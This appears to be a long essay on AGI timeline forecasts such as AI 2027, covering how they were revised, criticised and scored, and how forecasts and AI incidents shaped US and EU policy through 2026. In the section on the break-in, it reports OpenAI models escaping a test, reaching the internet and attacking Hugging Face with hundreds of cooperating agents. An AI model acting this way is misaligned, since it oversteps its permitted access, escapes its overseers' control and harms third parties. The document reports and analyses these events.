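*AI 2027* took less care with its date. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the launch that the story still centred on 2027 because Kokotajlo considered that the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a prominent note saying that its authors' medians had been later than 2027.

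A footnote to the joint essay in Asterisk shows how far the medians for strong AGI had moved by then:

| Author | At publication, April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

These delays of two to four years are small compared with earlier shifts toward sooner dates. Lifland and colleagues traced Kokotajlo's median from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, and Lifland's from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Few newspapers reported those shifts, but several reported the delay. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that a "doom timeline" had moved, with self-directed coding now expected in the 2030s instead of 2027 and superintelligence in 2034.

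Lifland and colleagues objected that such articles compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the output of a new model, which by default used Lifland's assumptions rather than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's own median for AI as good as top experts had moved from 2028 to December 2030. They admitted they had made the mistake easy by not displaying their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently.

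Then, in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which brought their medians close to the year in the title again.

This makes Ord's prediction more important. In April 2025, Kokotajlo put the chance of a quiet 2027 above 50%, so anyone who mocked him for one would have misread him. He and his co-authors now expect a major milestone in 2027. If nobody slows AI down and the milestone doesn't arrive, their forecast will have been wrong.

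The forecasters' methods give different dates, so their forecast could easily miss. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model gives a median of February 2027 when the forecasters keep only the runs that match METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) adds that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. Moving from that to AI that beats experts in every field may require data from outside AI research, which would take time to collect. If so, the forecast of a superhuman researcher could come true in 2027, but many people would probably still call it a failure because the public would see nothing it recognised from the story.

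### What critics said about the model and its influence

A blogger called titotal had planned to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail. But it kept spreading, so titotal examined the code behind its timeline forecast. Part of that forecast extrapolates AI's time horizon, the length of the programming tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The forecast gave a 45% chance that the time horizon would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, even without AI speeding up research.

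Titotal objected that no data supported this assumption and that the authors had chosen the particular curve arbitrarily. The blogger also found that they had used their own guesses in place of a curve fitted to test results, and that a graph they had shared online didn't show a typical run of their model.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They accepted several of the mistakes and awarded titotal $500, but defended the main assumption. Lifland argued that an AI that can do 100-year projects probably needs to learn little more to do 1,000-year ones, whereas going from one-day projects to ten-day ones may be hard. Without that assumption, he thought superhuman programming by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, though still above 10%. He also thought publishing a flawed model was better than leaving people to guess how the authors had reached their dates.

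A reader answered that the model had so many adjustable numbers that it mostly reproduced its authors' intuitions. Those intuitions might be good, the reader said, but they are a different kind of evidence from a trend in the data. Lifland conceded that he had probably tuned the numbers to some extent without meaning to, and that the forecast had no prominent statement of how much it relied on judgement. He hesitated to add a disclaimer because it might lead outsiders to dismiss the forecast as useless, though he admitted this could be a rationalisation.

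That hesitation is a large part of the credibility problem. A disclaimer makes a forecast less persuasive today, but it protects the forecaster if the date is wrong. Fast progress since then doesn't refute titotal, because a poorly supported model can still give roughly the right date. The newer model also failed in November, when METR's estimate went beyond what even its most aggressive version had predicted.

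After Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that his forecast was now around 2030, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent AI sceptic, repeated his earlier charge that stories like AI 2027 are "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he argued that these stories help the companies raise enormous sums by making AGI seem imminent, and that independent authors make the claim more believable than the companies could. He noted that Vice President Vance had mentioned the scenario, and he thought the United States had built its national AI policy around a fantasy.

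A later essay by Marcus, *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, extends this argument to the military. He thinks the forecasts helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the country's survival. He suspects they also contributed to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's clash with Anthropic, which had resisted letting its AI be used for mass surveillance or for drones that operate without human control.

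Marcus's argument is about the story's effects, and people who want power may well find such a technology attractive, even though a story in which AI probably kills everyone is an odd way to advertise it. He has little evidence for those effects. Investors also have a simpler reason to back the companies, which is that they have paying customers. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by September 2026, while *AI 2027* had expected the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion by then.

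Marcus worries that officials believe the forecasts, while Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that officials will stop believing them. Stating the uncertainty more clearly would help with Ó hÉigeartaigh's problem but do little about Marcus's, because a government told there is a 30% chance of a decisive weapon may want it nearly as much as one told it is certain.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd's October 2026 review found that almost everyone, including Todd himself, had expected too little progress. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and it scored 53% a year before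 that. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel on both tests.

He gives two reasons. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he wasn't sure this would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. At low scores, steady progress tends to multiply the score, so going from 10% to 20% takes about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%, but he had been treating the first step as much bigger.

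The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that. Todd had given only a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

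Other records are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which people predicted AI's test scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test but 7 points too high on a well-known programming test (88% against an actual 81%), as Lifland and Kokotajlo report. People forecast most of these 2025 results fairly well, with errors in both directions. The evidence for a general underestimate comes largely from 2026.

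Sceptics also did better on the economy. Hanania found that the predicted growth and job losses did not happen. Todd and most other forecasters had correctly expected little effect on output or employment by now.

Someone who distrusts *AI 2027* because of its date should apply the same standard to the 2054 estimate and to Marcus's forecast. In his article on the postponed scenario, Marcus said flatly that AGI would not arrive in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. That is a firmer claim than Kokotajlo made about 2027.

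The standard is hard to apply evenly because people can see that an early forecast was wrong once its date passes, but a forecast of "not before 2040" can be proven wrong only if the technology arrives sooner. Someone who makes the later forecast can look sensible for years, and if they are wrong, everyone finds out too late to prepare.

### Why one forecast is hard to score

Most AGI forecasts are probabilities, and one year without AGI is only weak evidence about whether a probability was right. Suppose a bold forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving next year, a cautious one gives it 5%, and a reader thinks each is equally likely to have the right number. If the year passes without AGI, the reader should lower their confidence in the bold forecaster from 50% to 42%, because both forecasters considered that outcome likely. If AGI arrives, that confidence should rise to 86%.

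Repeated misses damage credibility more than a single miss. If both forecasters give the same odds every year and five years pass without the predicted event, confidence in the bold one should fall to 18%. So it wasn't irrational for the villagers in the fable to stop listening after repeated false alarms, though one false alarm would have been a poor reason to. A single miss also does more damage when the forecast was more confident. If the bold forecaster had said 60% and the cautious one 10%, one year without the event would reduce confidence in the bold forecaster to 31%. Lifland and colleagues are closer to that bold forecaster's position now than they were in 2025.

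A detailed scenario is harder to judge than a probability. Lifland told AXRP that he would have given perhaps a 10% to 20% chance to the particular goals the AI develops in the story, since any specific guess about them was unlikely to be right. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has only an 11% chance of getting them all right. Because a detailed story usually gets some things right and others wrong, critics and supporters can both find evidence for their side.

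The result also depends on how the grader combines the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the actual pace of progress in 2025 with the pace in their scenario. When they averaged over categories of prediction, progress was 58% to 66% as fast as predicted. When they counted each prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

Coding progress was running at 66% of the pace in the graph originally shared, which titotal had criticised, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecast's model. Depending on which comparison they used, a reader could fairly call the same forecast far too fast or almost exactly right.

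In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. Todd considers the scenario's record one of the most accurate available. Lifland and colleagues also listed misses: China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the survey they had chosen to track public attention to AI showed no increase. They suspected they had picked a bad measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. They may be right, but forecasters can easily improve their score if they can replace a measure after seeing the result.

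Definitions also change. The team used to forecast a "superhuman coder" and now forecasts the Automated Coder, a similar but slightly easier milestone, so a change in the date can partly reflect a change in the target. Ord expects people to disagree about whether AGI has arrived even after it has, so forecasters and their critics could disagree about whether a forecast was right.

A warning can also look mistaken because people acted on it. Before 2000, programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January because they stored years as two digits. They spent more than a decade fixing the problem, and the date passed with little trouble. Many people now remember the "Y2K bug" as a panic over nothing. If governments imposed a pause in 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appeared, AI 2027 could look foolish for the same reason.

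The team's condition that AI develops as fast as technically feasible deals with this, but it also gives forecasters an excuse. A forecaster who missed by six months could blame many small delays, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, unless they had said beforehand how much delay would break the condition.

The best remedy is to publish short-term predictions, such as forecasts of test scores and company revenue. *AI 2027* did this, so people could check it within months. But someone can predict revenue well and still be wrong about when AI will surpass human experts, as Tadepalli's objection shows.

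### Whether missed warnings reduce later response

The best evidence on false alarms comes from other fields, especially weather. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that American tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

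Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and got a different result. The actual false-alarm rate in someone's county didn't predict whether they took protective action. People's beliefs about that rate were also unrelated to the true rate, which suggests that many residents don't keep track. Deaths are stronger evidence than survey answers, so the cry-wolf effect is probably real in some places, but it doesn't always occur.

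Missed AI forecasts could damage credibility less than false tornado warnings do, or more. People hear tornado warnings often and find out within hours whether they were right. Few members of the public will remember what Kokotajlo's median forecast was in 2025, but journalists, lobbyists and officials are more likely to, and they can remind everyone else.

Opponents can still use a missed prediction a decade later. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, predicted that AI would replace radiologists within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (September 2026) cited this to argue against "sweeping bans and heavy-handed rules". Hinton now says that he was far too early and that he misunderstood the job. Cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and radiologists do much besides reading scans. His prediction was more nearly right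 about the technology, since by his estimate regulators have approved about 100 AI systems that interpret scans. People still listened when Hinton began warning about AI in 2023, despite the missed prediction.

Avoiding dates doesn't fully protect campaigners from accusations of crying wolf. One writer who supports AI safety work searched for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and asked for examples on Twitter. None of the replies met the writer's standard, although the request reached fewer than 10,000 people, many of them sympathetic. People who made the accusation mostly pointed to calls for regulation, such as the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, which gave no year for any disaster. They thought asking for strong rules implied that disaster was close.

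No study appears to have measured whether people who see an AI forecast fail pay less attention to the next one. *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovenian version of an *MIT Technology Review* article by Lovely, reports that two of President Trump's advisers said in 2025 that events had proved the warnings wrong. But both came from technology investing and may have opposed strict rules anyway. To show that a missed date reduced support for regulation, researchers would need to find officials who favoured it until the date passed.

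## What has moved governments to act

A bank collapse or an epidemic can open a policy window, a period when governments can take action that was not politically possible before. The window closes when attention moves elsewhere. People who publicise short AI timelines hope that a credible early date can open one before anything goes badly wrong.

Recent US policy offers useful evidence. In January 2025 the Trump administration ended the government's safety-testing requirements for AI, and in June 2026 it asked companies to submit their most powerful models for testing. Officials could have justified this reversal by citing a forecast, a capability a model had demonstrated, an incident, or a warning from inside an AI company. Stated reasons aren't always the real ones, but they show which arguments officials thought would persuade people.

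### Washington in 2025

Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and three days later he signed an order that effectively ended the testing requirements, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. In February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". In June the US AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body, became CAISI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. These arguments were about competition and freedom from rules, and did not depend on when AGI would arrive.

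The ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House passed that May, made it harder to debate AI policy without discussing timelines. Ten years might be reasonable for a technology that changes slowly, but if AGI arrived by 2030, the ban would still have five years to run. Amodei argued in the *New York Times* in June that a ten-year ban was far too blunt because AI could change the world fundamentally within two years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill without noticing the ban, came to oppose the ban partly because nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Someone with long timelines could share her objection, since it requires only that the future is uncertain.

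The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Opponents had also defended states' rights and existing state laws that protected children and artists, so the vote doesn't show that timelines changed many minds. But timelines can be relevant to ordinary legislative debates, because anyone who proposes to freeze the law for a fixed period has to assume something about how much will change in that time.

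OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people had expected a much bigger advance. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on Twitter that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful" and was "now effectively proven wrong". One model was weak evidence for that claim, since hardly any forecasters had expected AGI as early as 2025 and GPT-5 was roughly on the existing trend. It seemed a small step partly because users compared it with the several improved models OpenAI had released since GPT-4. Even Gary Marcus, who argued in the *New York Times* that GPT-5 should make governments rethink their AI policies, expected AGI within about 8 to 15 years.

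Krishnan used a forecast to argue for doing less. But the administration had opposed safety rules since January, so his statement defended an existing policy and can't have caused it.

Congress took AGI more seriously in its annual defence act. In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a US Senate bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. Congress enacted a version of it in December as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The section requires senior officials to analyse, over several time horizons, the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI. They must also study whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI and recommend how to keep humans able to override advanced AI.

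This is the clearest American case of legislators acting on an expectation about future AI. But Congress named no year and didn't define AGI, so the committee must decide which milestone to forecast. Legislators also risked little by ordering a study, because a study restricts no company. Brundage thought that timeline research had already provided much of its value by making AGI a respectable subject. The committee fits that view, since it is led by the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

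The Pentagon's AGI committee must report by 31 January 2027, and its mandate ends on 31 December 2027. If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher is likely to arrive during 2027, the committee could end within months of that arrival.

### The return of model reviews

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in the main operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By early May, officials were discussing formal government reviews of new models before release. Trump's officials had once mocked this Biden-era idea, Platformer notes. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models.

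Trump signed an order on 2 June that invites companies to submit their most powerful models for up to 30 days of testing before release. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), but Trump called off a signing in May because he worried about losing ground to China. Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft would have made the review compulsory. The final order rules out any licensing requirement and, according to Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, exempts open-source models, the kind Chinese companies release.

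Officials said they acted because of what AI could already do. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described models that can find unknown flaws, write code to exploit them and carry out complex operations with very little human help. MeriTalk's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order Seeking Oversight of Frontier Models* reports that policymakers and security officials increasingly cited Mythos as evidence. In the order, Trump promised to keep working with industry "as these capabilities evolve", but he didn't say when he expected any particular capability to emerge.

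The AI model Mythos worked much like a trigger, except that nobody had agreed on a response beforehand. Officials had to design one after the model existed, which gave them plenty of time to reconsider because of concerns about China.

The government also acted abruptly that same month, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The European AI Forum, an industry body that wants Europe to rely on its own technology, says the order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own experts working on the models, and that officials disclosed neither its legal basis nor how long it would last. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone, according to tportal's *Von der Leyen*. Officials disclosed so little that it's hard to know exactly what the government feared, but the order concerned models that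 people were already using.

### The break-in and the insiders

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from one of the company's tests, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. Hundreds of AI agents worked together in the attack, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

Some legislators responded directly to this incident. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited it on 9 September when they announced a bill on controlling AI agents, as WLRN reports, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI. But the break-in alone hadn't been enough to change many legislators' view of AI. Sanger and Volz found that until that same week, they had thought of it mainly in terms of unpopular data centres.

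On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it within hours, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. More than 1,300 computer scientists had also called for a slowdown, in a letter meant to echo Einstein's warning to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons.

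Congress reacted within days. One Republican wanted a special session on AI, a Democrat called for a new regulatory agency, and House Democrats considered a select committee. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible for technology, said on television, "This is scary stuff." The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said he discussed a "path forward" on legislation with Senator Amy Klobuchar on the night of Amodei's essay, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026).

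The warnings contained forecasts. Coxon wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade", and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10%. Timelines therefore reached Congress that month as part of personal warnings rather than as probability curves.

Who gave the warnings seems to have mattered more than the dates. A policy adviser told the *Wall Street Journal*, whose report the Hindustan Times republished, that most politicians had never heard from an AI researcher. Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's chief of staff after the 2008 financial crisis, told AP that he had never known an industry or a chief executive to ask for regulation. People find a warning more believable when the speaker has something to lose. Some officials still didn't believe the warnings. Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts asking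 whether Coxon had coordinated with campaign groups, though Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

The letter, the resignation and the essay came so close together, all after the break-in, that it's impossible to say which of these events alarmed Congress most. Senator Mark Warner told AP that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". Even then, the House had only four working days left before the midterm campaign, and it passed nothing.

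### Trump, the midterms and the bills

Trump's position moved back and forth. When a reporter asked on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any." On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. About a week later he suggested an "AI Force" that would help AI grow but also look out for "BAD" (Graham, 2026, *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry*).

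On 29 September Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to The Journal's *After a packed-out White House lunch, Trump and tech bosses agree*. Later that day he announced a voluntary safety accord with technology executives. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that the accord includes internal risk reviews and external audits but is not legally enforceable. Musk said companies would be "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than grading only their own. Trump then signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that requires federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows.

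Trump already says AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and he concludes that the United States must build it faster than China does. Advocates often assume instead that officials who come to expect transformative AI will want to make it safer. A forecast that it will arrive sooner could strengthen Trump's conclusion as easily as weaken it.

In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they don't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). Later that month, Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026) reported that he told foreign leaders AI's "bad elements" need careful management but his government opposes robust regulation. These shifts are too small and inconsistent to attribute to any one event.

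Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. These are mostly complaints about the present. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI decided few races above the local level, but that the Democratic victory made strong AI legislation much more likely.

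Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that by early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI: the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. None is law. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, which could be a response to the summer's break-in. The draft would also limit how fast models gain new abilities, which makes most sense if much more capable models are expected soon.

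| Date | What happened | What officials pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump ended safety-testing requirements | Innovation and American leadership |
| July 2025 | Senate removed the ten-year ban on state AI laws | Mainly states' rights and existing protections, with timelines among the arguments |
| August 2025 | Krishnan dismissed imminent AGI (a statement, not a decision) | A forecast he thought GPT-5 had disproved |
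| December 2025 | Congress created the Pentagon committee | Possible progress towards AGI, with no date |
| June 2026 | Trump set up voluntary model reviews | Hacking ability that Mythos had demonstrated |
| June 2026 | Government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models | National security, with few details |
| September 2026 | Bill on AI agents and Hawley's investigation | The Hugging Face break-in |
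| September 2026 | Calls for a special session and a select committee | Insiders' warnings, after the break-in |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Companies' willingness to police themselves |
| December 2026 | Three major bills pending | A mixture: some provisions fit recent incidents, others expected progress |

Officials cited forecasts mostly in 2025, when they had less other evidence to cite. Once a model could find thousands of software flaws, people could argue without a forecast that such a model might be dangerous.

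### A date in Brussels

The most prominent case of a leader citing a specific date is European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's speech at the Annual EU Budget Conference (von der Leyen, 2025). She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that the Commission now expected this "already next year", meaning 2026.

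She used the date to argue for a more flexible budget. The EU commits 90% of its budget in advance, and the flexible part is worth less than 4%. She also cited floods, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, all of which had forced the Commission to improvise. The forecast illustrated her case for flexibility, but the case would have been about as strong if she had said 2035 instead of 2026, or left AI out.

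That November, 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement, objecting that it relied on technology executives' marketing rather than scientific evidence (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A Commission spokesperson then made a much weaker claim than the one in the speech, telling RTÉ that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*).

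Shrishak and Birhane (2025) go further than the other critics, arguing in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that speculation about AGI has shaped what the EU spends. Their best evidence is the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also cite the EU's aim to triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years, and the Commission's own generative AI project, which will cost about €7 million over three years. But a government might want data centres to depend less on American companies, and a generative AI office tool can be useful without AGI. The plan shows that officials had accepted the forecast, but it doesn't show that they would have spent less without it.

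The Commission's 2026 date has proved more accurate than the scientists probably expected. After November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it would be odd to deny that AI approached human reasoning that year. The scientists' complaint about method is still fair, because the Commission trusted people who were selling the product and could have been right by luck.

In September 2026 von der Leyen backed a slowdown in AI development, and this time she gave no date. Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) reports that she cited models that would soon allow hacking "on a level we never thought possible", rogue agents, and chief executives who wanted to slow down. She was still relying on executives, but now they were asking for restraint. She announced modest steps, which were partnerships with countries such as Canada and Britain on testing and security,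 and a meeting with the leading AI companies, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026).

### Why forecasts rarely become strategy

Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes about the politics of AI, offered an explanation for this record before most of it happened. In *Powerless Predictions*, written the month after *AI 2027* came out, he says that some people produce sophisticated forecasts and others draft and promote policies, but almost nobody works out what the forecasts imply for political strategy. Some people in the field told him this work happens in secret, but he doubts it because past campaigns would have been better planned if it did.

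Leicht's examples come from the campaigns of 2023 and 2024. Advocates didn't foresee that AI's growing economic value would turn governments such as France's against safety rules. They didn't expect that allying with one side in American politics would make President Biden's order an easy target. They also defended rules based on computing power as it became a worse guide to what a model could do. He thinks people who took their own predictions seriously could have anticipated all this, though these developments are easier to call predictable now than in 2023.

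He thinks forecasting matters more in AI than in most areas of policy because AI changes quickly, politicians have few fixed opinions about it, and strong economic interests block action most of the time. Advocates therefore depend on brief opportunities and have to prepare for them. He proposes that each organisation bet on one specific prediction. An organisation that expects job losses to come first would build alliances with unions and hire people who know labour policy. If its prediction is wrong, it may become almost useless, but if organisations bet on different predictions, one of them would be ready for whichever opportunity comes.

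Leicht's proposal is nearly the opposite of Elmore's advice to choose plans that work on any timeline. But Leicht mostly wants predictions about the order of events, not the date of AGI. In 2025 it would have been useful to know that hacking would alarm officials before mass unemployment did, and nobody could have learned that from a median date for AGI. His proposal also requires funders to support several conflicting bets, but funders who read the same forecasts may all choose the same one.

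In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht warns advocates not to count on a shock to persuade governments to act. He compares such a shock to Germany's increasingly aggressive talk and seizures of land in the early 1930s. France responded by building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that the German army went around. An AI shock might never come, because safeguards could prevent small disasters without preventing large ones, and because near-misses rarely make national headlines. If one did come, people might not recognise it, since an AI-assisted cyberattack can look like the work of skilled hackers. A shock could also draw attention to the wrong problem. A scandal over deepfakes, for example, might produce strict rules for fake videos and leave politicians less interested in AI when a worse danger appeared.

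Several of these fears did not come true in 2026. Mythos was a near-miss, because Anthropic announced the danger and restricted the model before anyone caused a disaster with it, but the government still changed course. OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, so nobody had to spend years tracing the attack. Leicht also expected the first shock to matter most, because politicians would settle into positions after it, but Congress paid more attention in September than after Mythos in the spring.

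Events have better supported his worry about the quality of the response. Officials left open-source models out of the June review. Their order about foreign nationals ended with Anthropic cutting off every user, and the September alarm produced an accord that no court can enforce. But calmer deliberation hadn't produced much either. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group that had studied AI recommended spending at least $32 billion to develop it and build in safeguards, and AP reports that little came of it.

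### Forecasts as preparation

Forecasts can contribute to a law even when officials cite something else as their reason for acting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frightening event leads to a good law 10% of the time if nobody has prepared, and 30% of the time if people have spent years drafting proposals because they believed a forecast. The officials would truthfully say that the event made them act, even though two-thirds of the good laws passed after such preparation would not have passed without it.

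The model reviews are the best evidence for this reading. When Mythos alarmed officials in 2026, the government already had a body that tested AI models and, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic dating from 2024. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) had argued that AI safety institutes were the main lasting gain from the political opening that ChatGPT created. Leicht thought advocates had wasted goodwill by pushing for binding rules on dangers that didn't exist yet, and that institutions would have more influence once the dangers were concrete. He also feared for the American institute if Trump revoked Biden's order. Trump revoked it, but the institute survived under a new name, and the administration turned to it a year later.

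Legislators also had drafts to work from. Thune and Klobuchar were revising a bill they had first introduced in November 2023. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had published a discussion draft several weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation claims in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it helped save another provision of the 2026 defence act, on assessing AI models, during negotiations between the two chambers. Advocacy groups have good reason to exaggerate their influence, but it's plausible that people who had been working on AI for years were useful to busy legislators.

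It's less clear that forecasts caused the preparation. ChatGPT came out a year before the Thune–Klobuchar bill, and using it may have impressed legislators more than any prediction. Testing a dangerous product before selling it is also an old idea, and an official could apply it to AI without having heard of AGI. In June 2026, according to tportal, von der Leyen compared reviewing AI models to testing aircraft before they fly.

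Proposals that don't match any past incident are better evidence that forecasts influence policy. Rogue agents and software attacks explain why a legislator would want off switches and security tests. They don't so easily explain the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, under which CAISI would track how far AI can develop its own successors. Forecasters spent years describing how that process might run out of control, and neither Mythos nor the break-in was an example of it. But companies' reports of how much AI was speeding up their research could also have prompted the bill, so it doesn't prove that forecasts did.

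Researchers could learn more from the drafting history of these measures. Forecasts probably contributed if congressional staff were already writing a provision in 2025 and citing timeline research in their memos, but probably didn't if the first draft appeared after Mythos and covered only hacking. Interviews would also help if researchers asked staff when and why they started working on AI, as well as what persuaded them in 2026. Someone who took a job in AI policy because of a 2022 forecast might now talk only about Hugging Face.

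Researchers could also compare governments, since they all learned about Mythos at about the same time. If countries with AI safety institutes responded faster than similar countries without them, the institutes probably helped. But governments that set up institutes were already more worried about AI, so researchers would also need to know why each institute was founded and whether officials relied on forecasts in deciding to found it.

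The Pentagon committee may provide a more direct test of whether timelines change what a government does. Congress told the committee to analyse forecasts and set measurable goals for budgets and resources, and the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the report. If the Pentagon then moves money or staff because the committee expects AGI by a particular time, researchers will have a documented case.
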